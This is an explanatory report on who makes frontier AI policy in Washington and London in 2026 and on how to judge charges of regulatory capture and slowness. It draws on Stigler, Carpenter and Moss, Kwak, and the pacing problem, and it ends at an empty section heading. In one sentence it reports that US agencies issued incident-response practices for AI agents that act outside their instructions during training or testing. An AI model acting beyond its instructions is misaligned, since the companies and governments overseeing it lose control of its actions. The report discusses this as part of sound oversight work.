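# Frontier AI policy in Washington and London: who makes it, and whether it is captured by industry or too slow

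## Who makes frontier AI policy in Washington and London

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, technical standards and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to manage frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies make such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have their headquarters in the United States, so Washington has the most direct legal authority over them. London matters because the British government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that tests leading models before their public release.

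Critics in both countries complain that the AI industry has turned frontier AI policy to its own advantage, which political scientists call regulatory capture, and that the policy arrives too late. Judging either complaint requires knowing who could have acted and with what powers. A legislature that could pass a law in a week but doesn't is more responsible for inaction than an office that cannot compel companies to do anything.

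### Washington: the executive branch

The president can order federal agencies to act, veto bills, bargain with companies and choose the people who run the agencies, though the Senate must confirm the senior ones. On AI, Donald Trump has relied heavily on bargaining. On 29 September 2026 he and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to audits and internal controls. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One of two executive orders from the same day required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so some official names changed that autumn.

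Trump's officials disagree about how much further to go. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worry that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition. In October, the task of reconciling them fell to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December, still links him to the group's leadership.

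The Department of Commerce has one very weak power over frontier AI and one very strong one. The weak one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and measurement methods and does not regulate anybody. NIST houses the federal AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It can test a model before release only if the company agrees. Companies often do. According to Curi's sources, the voluntary reviews that Commerce manages had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. The terms of those reviews are harder to establish, because the White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August and did not publish it, according to CBS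 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

CAISI's place in the government was also uncertain at the end of the year. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which PBS carried, adds that the center had no permanent director and a $10 million annual allocation. Some critics fear that officials could now soften its findings to please the industry. Others expect that closeness to Trump will bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The story relies on two unnamed former officials and includes no case of an altered finding, so it documents only an opportunity for interference.

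The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office in the same department, has strong powers. Companies need its licence to sell controlled chips abroad. It can also put a foreign firm on its Entity List, after which American suppliers need a licence to send that firm controlled goods. Breaking these rules can be a crime. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centers, and on 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bureau has no comparable power over the release of models in the United States.

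The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. It can demand documents from companies, challenge mergers and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct. That last power gives voluntary promises a little more weight, because a company that publishes a safety commitment and quietly ignores it risks a deception case. But the FTC normally acts after the event, and it cannot make a company submit a model for testing. Congress designed it as an independent commission, but in October 2026 Trump gave its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, a leading part in the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so Ferguson now helps to write the president's AI strategy as well as leading a law-enforcement body.

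The defence and intelligence agencies influence frontier AI as customers and as experts. The Pentagon can write conditions into its contracts, but these bind only the companies that want the sale. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, know how attackers work. In the autumn of 2026 both agencies joined CAISI in issuing ten practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices, which are also voluntary, include notifying the government.

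### Congress and its committees

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees. The House and Senate commerce committees handle consumer technology and therefore much of AI. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversee export controls, the armed services committees write the annual defence bill, and the appropriations committees decide how much NIST and other federal agencies may spend. A committee can summon witnesses, subpoena documents and rewrite bills. Most bills fail because a committee never acts on them. The chair comes from the chamber's majority party and largely decides the committee's agenda.

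Oversight can matter even when no bill is moving. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, released Commerce's licensing records on chip sales to China on 19 November 2026, letting outsiders see which Chinese buyers the department had approved. But jurisdiction over AI is divided among many committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. By the end of November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues summarise.

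### What an order, a rule and a statute can do

American governments act on AI mainly through three legal instruments, which differ in how quickly they can be adopted, whom they bind and how long they last.

| | Executive order | Agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes it** | The president alone | An agency, using a power that Congress gave it | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |
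| **Speed** | Days or weeks | Often a year or more; much less for export controls | Often years; faster as part of a bill that has to pass |
| **Force** | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through a power already in law | Binds companies, within the limits of the statute behind it | Binds companies and agencies, and can override state law |
| **Durability** | The next president can revoke it in a day | An agency must normally repeat the whole procedure to undo it; courts can annul it | Lasts until Congress changes it or a court finds it unconstitutional |

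The "super intelligence" order illustrates the first column. It applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and covers correspondence, communications and "non-statutory documents". A president can change the terms agencies use in such documents but cannot amend an act of Congress. In June 2026 Trump ordered the government to set up scrutiny of frontier models before release. For the same reason, that scheme is voluntary, since no federal statute obliges a company to hand over a model for testing. A later president can also revoke an order, as Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025 with the long AI order President Biden had signed in October 2023.

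Rules take longer because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a draft, invite public comments, and take account of the important ones before issuing a final text. Companies have the staff to write long comments and the lawyers to sue afterwards. They have had a better chance in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. This makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new technology. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the comment procedure, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security could act twice in eight days.

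A statute is the strongest of the three and the hardest to get. Senate rules ordinarily require 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a bill, so members with an AI proposal look for a larger bill that Congress has to pass. In November 2026 they were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported the idea.

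Policymakers disagree about whether a statute is desirable at all. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that it would be a mistake to fix rules on "a static set of knowledge". He and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards expose executives to serious liability under securities law, and that this liability can achieve much of what regulation would. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that the force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

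Kupor's worry about obsolescence applies mainly to a statute that spells out technical requirements, and much less to one that lets an agency demand tests and update the details by rule. His point about securities law is also incomplete, because that law protects investors from misleading statements, and a company could describe a dangerous model honestly and still release it.

### The 2026 midterms and January 2027

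Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. By 24 November they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races open, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), which carried the Associated Press count. Lau and colleagues gave the same figures on 1 December. The party flipped nine Senate seats, its largest midterm gain there since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). AI seems to have played some part in the vote. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The poll's wording combines two issues, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and cared very little about frontier models.

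Republicans chair the committees until the new Congress convenes. House members elect their Speaker on 3 January 2027, and Jeffries is in line for the post, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats then take over every committee and its subpoena power. They and their allies have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how the administration handled chip exports. In the Senate they can also block the president's nominees. Some Democrats also wanted to change the committee structure. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator, had backed a joint House and Senate committee on AI, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea.

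The Democrats cannot easily make law, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and has promised to use it. "I'll become Mr. Veto," he said in an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". The Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the number needed to end debate on a bill that every Republican opposes. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need eleven Republican senators and, on the November count, 31 Republican representatives. A federal AI statute before 2029 therefore almost certainly needs the president's signature. It probably has the best chance of passing as part of a bill that he also needs, such as the defence bill or one of the twelve annual spending bills.

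States can pass their own AI laws unless a valid federal law overrides (preempts) them, and New York and California have already done so for frontier developers. The November elections gave Democrats 30 of the 50 governorships, six more than before, and full control of government in six more states. Democrats also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue companies under state consumer law without federal approval.

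### London: the centre, the testers and the regulators

Until July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran British AI policy and sponsored AISI, which means it funded AISI and answered for it in Parliament. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, then abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI, according to its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The changes took effect from 21 July where practicable, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Department DBT Renamed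 DBIST And Assumes Wider Responsibilities* (2026).

The Cabinet Office has therefore been AISI's sponsor since July 2026. It is less clear who would write a law on frontier AI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places AI regulation in the business department, but the official fact sheet assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and does not mention AI regulation. Burnham cut the post of technology secretary and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. In the same article, an industry executive welcomed the promotion but warned that any such restructuring brings friction. That is a fair concern about a government that critics already call slow, though nobody has measured the delay.

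No. 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, has few formal powers over AI but considerable practical influence. The prime minister appoints and dismisses ministers and settles disputes between their departments. Burnham has added an AI Taskforce and an AI adviser at the centre of government. The July reorganisation shows how much a prime minister can do alone, whereas an American president would need an act of Congress to abolish a department.

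AISI tests frontier models, studies their risks and advises ministers. Like CAISI, it depends on the companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), an 18 November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. The committee also noted that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach, build most of the leading models. Parliament can still set conditions for selling a model in the United Kingdom, but it cannot easily send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco.

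The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. It warns organisations about threats and helps them recover from attacks. Like AISI, it advises but does not regulate. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the two bodies were working out how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents.

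In Britain, the power to compel companies lies instead with regulators that Parliament created for other purposes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, and the Competition and Markets Authority polices mergers and market power. Other regulators cover personal data, finance and medicines. They can investigate companies without their consent, and most can fine them. But each can act on AI only where it is used in the regulator's own field. A bank that uses a model to help it lend money answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, but the company that trained the model has no duty to any regulator to test its safety before release. The Commons committee found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

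Select committees are the closest British equivalent of congressional committees, but they are much weaker. Each examines the spending, administration and policy of a department. The business committee has eleven members from three parties, seven of them from the governing Labour Party. It can call witnesses and publish recommendations, and by convention ministers reply within about two months. It cannot rewrite a bill, block an appointment or withhold money. This committee published Parliament's most detailed recent report on AI safety, but because of the reorganisation, AISI answers to a different department from the one it examines.

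### How a government bill gets parliamentary time

Before each parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year, British government departments ask a cabinet committee to include their bills in the legislative programme. There are always more bids than places. A department has to show that its policy is ready, that the policy requires legislation, and that other ministers agree. Specialist government lawyers draft the successful bills, and the King usually announces the main ones in the speech that opens the session. A department whose bid fails often has to wait another year.

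Once a bill has a place, the government controls most of its progress. The standing orders of the House of Commons give government business priority on most sitting days, and the majority approves a timetable for each bill. Members debate the bill's principle at second reading, go through the text line by line in a temporary committee, and vote again at the report stage and third reading. The House of Lords then repeats the process. The Lords can amend a bill and send it back, but under the Parliament Acts they can only delay most bills, by roughly a year. A bill that has not passed by the end of the session lapses, unless the Commons has agreed to carry it over.

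Parliament can legislate quickly when ministers want it to. On Saturday 12 April 2025, it took a bill through every stage in both Houses in one day, giving ministers the power to direct the running of British Steel's blast furnaces. A law on frontier AI would need more thought, and haste produces bad drafting. But a government with a secure majority can't easily blame Parliament's timetable for never having introduced one.

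Ministers have two quicker routes. They can make secondary legislation, which sets detailed rules under a power in an existing act. It is roughly equivalent to an American agency rule, and Parliament seldom rejects it. They can also add clauses to a bill that already has a place in the government's legislative programme. In October 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office proposed to look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to have serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported.

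### The people who do the work

Ministers and senators originate very little of this policy themselves. Civil servants write the options papers and legal instructions, and they remember what the last government tried. In Britain they are permanent and politically neutral up to the top of a department. In the United States, a new president replaces roughly 4,000 officials with his own appointees. This quickly brings in people with outside experience, such as Kupor, who came from Silicon Valley, but the government loses knowledge of what was tried before just as quickly.

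Governments rarely train people who know how to find out what an AI model can do, and mostly hire them from universities and AI companies. The AI Security Institute said in June 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer at the time, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A public testing body would struggle to do its job without people of that background, but if it employs many of them it may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable.

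Congressional aides write the bills and negotiate the wording, but there are few of them. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff for all the office's work, including answering constituents' letters, so one aide commonly covers technology along with several other subjects. Congress also closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Aides therefore need outside help, and many people offer it, including donor-funded fellows who work in the office but are not on its payroll.

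Company policy teams give policymakers information that nobody else has, such as internal test results and incident details, along with their views on what the law should say. Trade associations, such as TechNet in Washington and techUK in London, present a position on behalf of many firms, so each firm doesn't have to defend it in public. The companies no longer all want the same thing. The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026) describes how arguments over speed, safety and open models have moved from the laboratories into Congress, and argues that lawmakers can no longer treat the technology industry as a single lobby. Not every company request is for weaker oversight. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP.

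Think tanks supply detailed proposals and people who can explain them to a reporter or a committee, while campaigners apply pressure. After the midterms, the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, urged Democrats to call technology executives to hearings. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan to require incident reporting and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some contributions also go through formal channels, as when members of a NIST consortium of companies and researchers commented on the ten incident practices before the agencies issued them.

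### Divided power and concentrated power

The largest difference between Washington and London is the number of people who can block a law. A federal AI law in the United States has to get past committee chairs in two chambers, usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, the president's veto and then the courts. Opponents need to win at only one of those points. Because Congress struggles to pass laws, presidents issue orders that their successors cancel, and states pass laws that the companies then ask Congress to override. This division of power also constrains the companies, since one that has won over the White House still has to deal with the New York and California governments.

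In Washington, a law may be missing only because one of many people blocked it. A British government with a majority faces far fewer obstacles. The prime minister's party controls the Commons, the Lords can delay but seldom stop a bill, and no court can strike down an act of Parliament. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures, but Westminster can legally override them. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in July 2024, so if the United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI more than two years later, the main reason must be what ministers chose or who persuaded them.

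## What regulatory capture and slowness mean, and what would prove them

A government that has not passed a frontier AI statute may have given in to the companies, doubted that a statute would work, or given other bills priority. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how to tell such explanations apart, and the best-known text in the field made this look easier than it is.

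### Stigler: regulation as something industries want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler attacked the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Later writers treated the article as the founding statement of "regulatory capture", although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

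Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fix prices. He thought most industries with enough political strength would choose control of entry rather than a cash subsidy, because newcomers would soon arrive to share the subsidy. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed American airlines. It had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

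In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because learning about each such policy and voting on it would burden them far more than the policy does. The companies each have a lot at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Frontier AI fits the description well, with a handful of companies on one side and the whole public on the other. That gives the companies a motive and an advantage, but it doesn't show that they have captured policy.

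Stigler's evidence had the same limitation. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks competed with them less) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is roughly what one would expect if farmers and railroads had influenced the legislators, but a correlation between rules and interests doesn't show that they did. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more telling. A truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served one station could carry 14,000.

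He also noticed that politics gives small firms more influence than they have in the market, which people who apply his theory to large AI companies tend to leave out. When Washington shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 percent. So a leading company that asks for regulation can't be sure it will like the result.

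Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, later offered a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can protect the public on balance and still hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the bank rules that Congress passed in 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. A heavier burden on small firms is therefore a real drawback of regulation, but weak evidence that large firms arranged the rules.

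### Carpenter and Moss: what counts as proof

By the time of the 2008 financial crisis, people were blaming capture for almost every failure of government. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard thought that most of these claims lacked solid evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

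- state what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that others could show the statement to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Accusers skip the last requirement most often. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made useful to the railroads and would come to see things their way. Historians and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to do. A leaked memo in which an AI company said it hoped to win over a testing institute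 would likewise prove only what the company hoped.

Finding out who gained from a regulation is also not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting shows how this method can mislead. Later writers attributed the decision to existing broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals off the air. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, summarises a study in which Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, so the broadcasters would have had little need to.

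The public interest is especially hard to define for frontier AI. Somebody who thinks that frontier models could cause a catastrophe will see capture in a weakened bill, while somebody who thinks that regulation would hand the lead to China will see a correction. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether repeated democratic majorities or economic calculation should define the public interest, but they ask anyone alleging capture to choose an account and defend it. That requirement at least stops people from inferring capture just because they dislike a policy.

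The standard is demanding and will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public and much lobbying leaves no record. Failing to prove capture therefore does not rule it out. The claim should still be judged as strong as the evidence allows, which will often be "plausible".

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's costs (*K*) and the value lost to capture (*C*) from its benefits (*B*). Capture is weak if the result, *B* − *K* − *C*, is still high enough to make the policy worth having, and strong if capture pushes it below that level. Suppose a testing scheme has benefits worth 100, costs of 40 and a break-even level of zero. If industry influence destroys 30 of the value, the net benefit is 30 and the public is still better off with the scheme. If it destroys 70, there is a net loss of 10 and the government should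 abolish or replace the scheme. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, the usual remedy is to repair a rule, and evidence of some industry influence is a poor argument for having no rule at all.

### Two opposite charges against AI companies

Critics make two opposing charges against AI companies. The first is that they block, delay or weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The second is that the leading companies want rules because they can pay for licences and audits that would put a start-up out of business. Stigler described this second kind, entry-barrier capture, and critics have accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of it over his September 2026 proposal to pace frontier development.

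Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the other kind. Every firm in an industry gains from lower compliance costs, so firms can easily agree to ask for them, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues found that the experts they interviewed also worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. The argument about agreement is a little less persuasive for frontier AI, because there are so few leading companies that they might agree on a barrier against everyone else.

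Together, the two charges can become impossible to refute, if a company that opposes a bill is guilty of corrosive capture and one that supports it is guilty of entry-barrier capture. The changes a company seeks to the bill's text are better evidence. A company trying to weaken a rule will ask for higher thresholds, later starting dates, smaller penalties or fewer duties, while one that wants a barrier will ask for duties that have high fixed costs and apply to its smaller rivals. A law that covers only the developers of the largest models makes a poor barrier, since most small rivals fall outside it, though it may still discourage a company about to grow past the threshold. A company can also do both, by supporting a bill in public while working to remove its most expensive clause.

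Federal preemption of state laws is ambiguous evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss describe it as a favourite deregulatory tool of George W. Bush's administration. Two federal banking agencies had used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to free the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. But one national rule can also spare a small company from following fifty different ones, so the important question is how much protection the federal law provides in place of the state laws it cancels. It also matters who cancels them. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation by elected legislators less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have more say over it.

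### Influence without payment

Officials may also favour an industry sincerely. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators are more willing to accept a view from people they regard as their own kind (identity), look up to (status) or know socially (relationships).

Kwak draws on experiments in which trivial differences changed behaviour. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another study, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, though the labels were in effect random. Kwak argues that bank regulators before 2008 had far stronger reasons to identify with bankers. Many had worked in banking or expected to, and no federal agency's main task was protecting consumers.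 When staff from a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook a man from the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The experiments show that such biases exist, but not how much they affect a decision that many officials discuss for months. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes for anyone to isolate this one. Carpenter and Moss apply their full standard here too, so a shift in officials' outlook counts as capture only if the companies deliberately produced it for private gain, at the public's expense.

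The AI testing bodies recruit partly from the industry. A list of former employers shows that officials were exposed to the industry's outlook, but not that this outlook changed a decision. To show that, a critic would need something more, such as a test or requirement that officials dropped after talking to a company, without new evidence to justify dropping it.

### Why governments might always be late

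The classic statement of the complaint about slowness is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma in governing any new technology. Early on, people do not know enough about its harms to regulate it well, because its effects become evident only once it is in wide use, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. By then, businesses and customers have built their habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A quick legislature doesn't escape the dilemma, since it can easily act too early and regulate the wrong thing.

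Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies develop ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. One of his examples, retold in the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), is an American law on air pollution. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically, so part of the law was bound to stop making sense.

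AI systems could become far more capable while a law to govern them is being passed. Evaluators often measure a system's ability by its task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes about half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months to pass, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *T*/*d* in the meantime. With a doubling time of four months, a 24-month legislative process allows six doublings, or 64-fold growth. A system that could do one-hour tasks when drafting began could do 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, when the law passed. With an older estimate of 207 days per doubling, the same 24 months allow about three and a half doublings, or roughly 12-fold growth.

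A faster process would help a lot but would not solve the problem. Cutting it to 12 months would reduce the growth from 64-fold to eightfold in the faster scenario, and from about 12-fold to a little over threefold in the slower one.

These figures overstate the difficulty for many rules, because a law goes out of date only in the parts that depend on what the technology can do. A list of forbidden capabilities, or a threshold set at a particular test score, may be useless after two years, but a duty to report serious incidents or publish safety tests works in much the same way whether the system can manage one hour of work or 64. The task horizon also measures only the length of test tasks that a system completes half the time, so its growth is not a measure of growing danger. The figures do show that the harm from having no rule can grow while legislators debate one, even if the wording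 they finally pass would have been just as good two years earlier.

### The case for going slowly

Some delay is useful, because a legislature that waits can learn which harms actually occur and may avoid a serious mistake. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, rejects a version of this argument in which the law largely leaves a technology alone until it nears public use. He does so partly because lawmakers who start late have more to learn at once, and partly because a design can become "locked in" when other systems come to depend on it.

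Laws can get locked in as well. Statutes are hard to repeal, and companies that have already paid to comply with one may prefer to keep it. A mistaken rule on frontier AI could therefore stay in force for decades after the models it was written for are gone. Marchant's suggested remedies include clauses that make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, compulsory periodic reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed technical rules. These remedies weaken the argument for waiting, because a legislature that can easily correct a mistake can reasonably act on less evidence. But they also give companies a regular opportunity to weaken the law.

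Fair procedures, such as public comment on agency rules and review by the courts, take time too. Stigler saw this as a drawback, and cited an estimate that federal reviews and their delays raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Moss and Carpenter see the same procedures as defences against capture, since they let outsiders object and let judges check the agency's reasons. A government that skips them to keep up with AI may make it easier for companies to get their way unseen.

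They are imperfect defences. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the banking agencies, proposed to extend its power to override state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and according to Kwak the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The consultation made these objections public, but the agency changed some details and kept the core of the plan.

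To prove that a long wait was a failure, a critic therefore also has to show that officials knew enough to act sooner, had a quicker way to do it, and weren't using the time to learn something or to hear from the people affected. If companies caused the delay on purpose and at the public's expense, the complaint about slowness becomes one about corrosive capture.

### The 2026 dispute over expertise

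The faster AI changes, the more officials depend on the people who build it. In *Debatable*, an April 2026 feature by the news outlet Semafor, Chalfant (2026) asked three people in Washington how much influence AI companies should have over the rules.

Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the movement of people between government and business. He argued that corporations exist to enrich their shareholders and cannot be trusted to serve the public, so AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought ignorance in government was the greater problem. He said that officials often don't know what to ask, and that rules that miss the fast-changing technical details would fail or even do harm. Nathan Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping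 its builders at a distance, because policy made without them would be ignorant and soon obsolete. Leamer leads Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates).

Hauser, Leamer and Chilukuri disagree less than their language suggests. Hauser wants the government to collect as much information from the companies as it can, which is not the isolation that Leamer attacks. Leamer accepts that academics, government experts and voters should have a role. Chilukuri wants more cooperation with industry, but also complains that campaign money and the revolving door have destroyed the trust that cooperation depends on. They mainly disagree about how far a company should go beyond supplying facts, and whether officials can check those facts.

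Hauser is right that knowing a model gives a company no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, but an official cannot write a workable test from that principle alone. Political scientist Nolan McCarty's work, which Moss and Carpenter discuss, partly supports Chilukuri. When a subject is very complex, regulators who honestly pursue the public interest may still have to rely on industry information, and the result will tend to favour industry. An industry-friendly outcome therefore does not by itself prove capture, and it can be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

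A company can choose which facts to share, or give officials more material than they can read. Moritz von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that governments need their own experts as well as contact with companies. The usual ways of borrowing expertise all carry risks. Advisory panels can fill up with industry members. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and critics accused it of producing a "positive vision" to delay real regulation. Temporary staff from companies bring skill but may expect to go back, and the evidence on how that prospect affects regulators is mixed. Some studies find that industry prefers to hire tougher regulators, while others find that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office.

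Von Knebel's most practical example comes from Peru, where two regulators publish the comments they receive, along with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. A practice like that would let Leamer's companies keep taking part while letting Hauser see what they said.

### Questions for judging a case

A bill, a testing institute and an export rule have little in common, but the same questions apply to each of them.

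- What did the companies ask for? Their position on particular clauses is better evidence than general statements for or against regulation.
- What did they do to get it? They may have met officials, paid for campaigns, offered jobs, supplied drafts or threatened to withdraw cooperation. Money shows how hard a company tried, and other evidence has to show whether it succeeded.
- What changed? The best evidence is a sequence of dated drafts or decisions, compared with a stated view of what the public needed.
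- What else could explain the change? Voters, party leaders, foreign governments or new technical evidence may have pushed the same way, as listeners and manufacturers did in the radio case.
- How many months passed from the problem to a decision, and from the decision to binding force? The clock should start when officials had credible evidence of the problem. A voluntary agreement may follow within weeks, but the second clock keeps running until a company has a legal duty that it cannot decline.

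## The 2023 executive order and the federal testing centre

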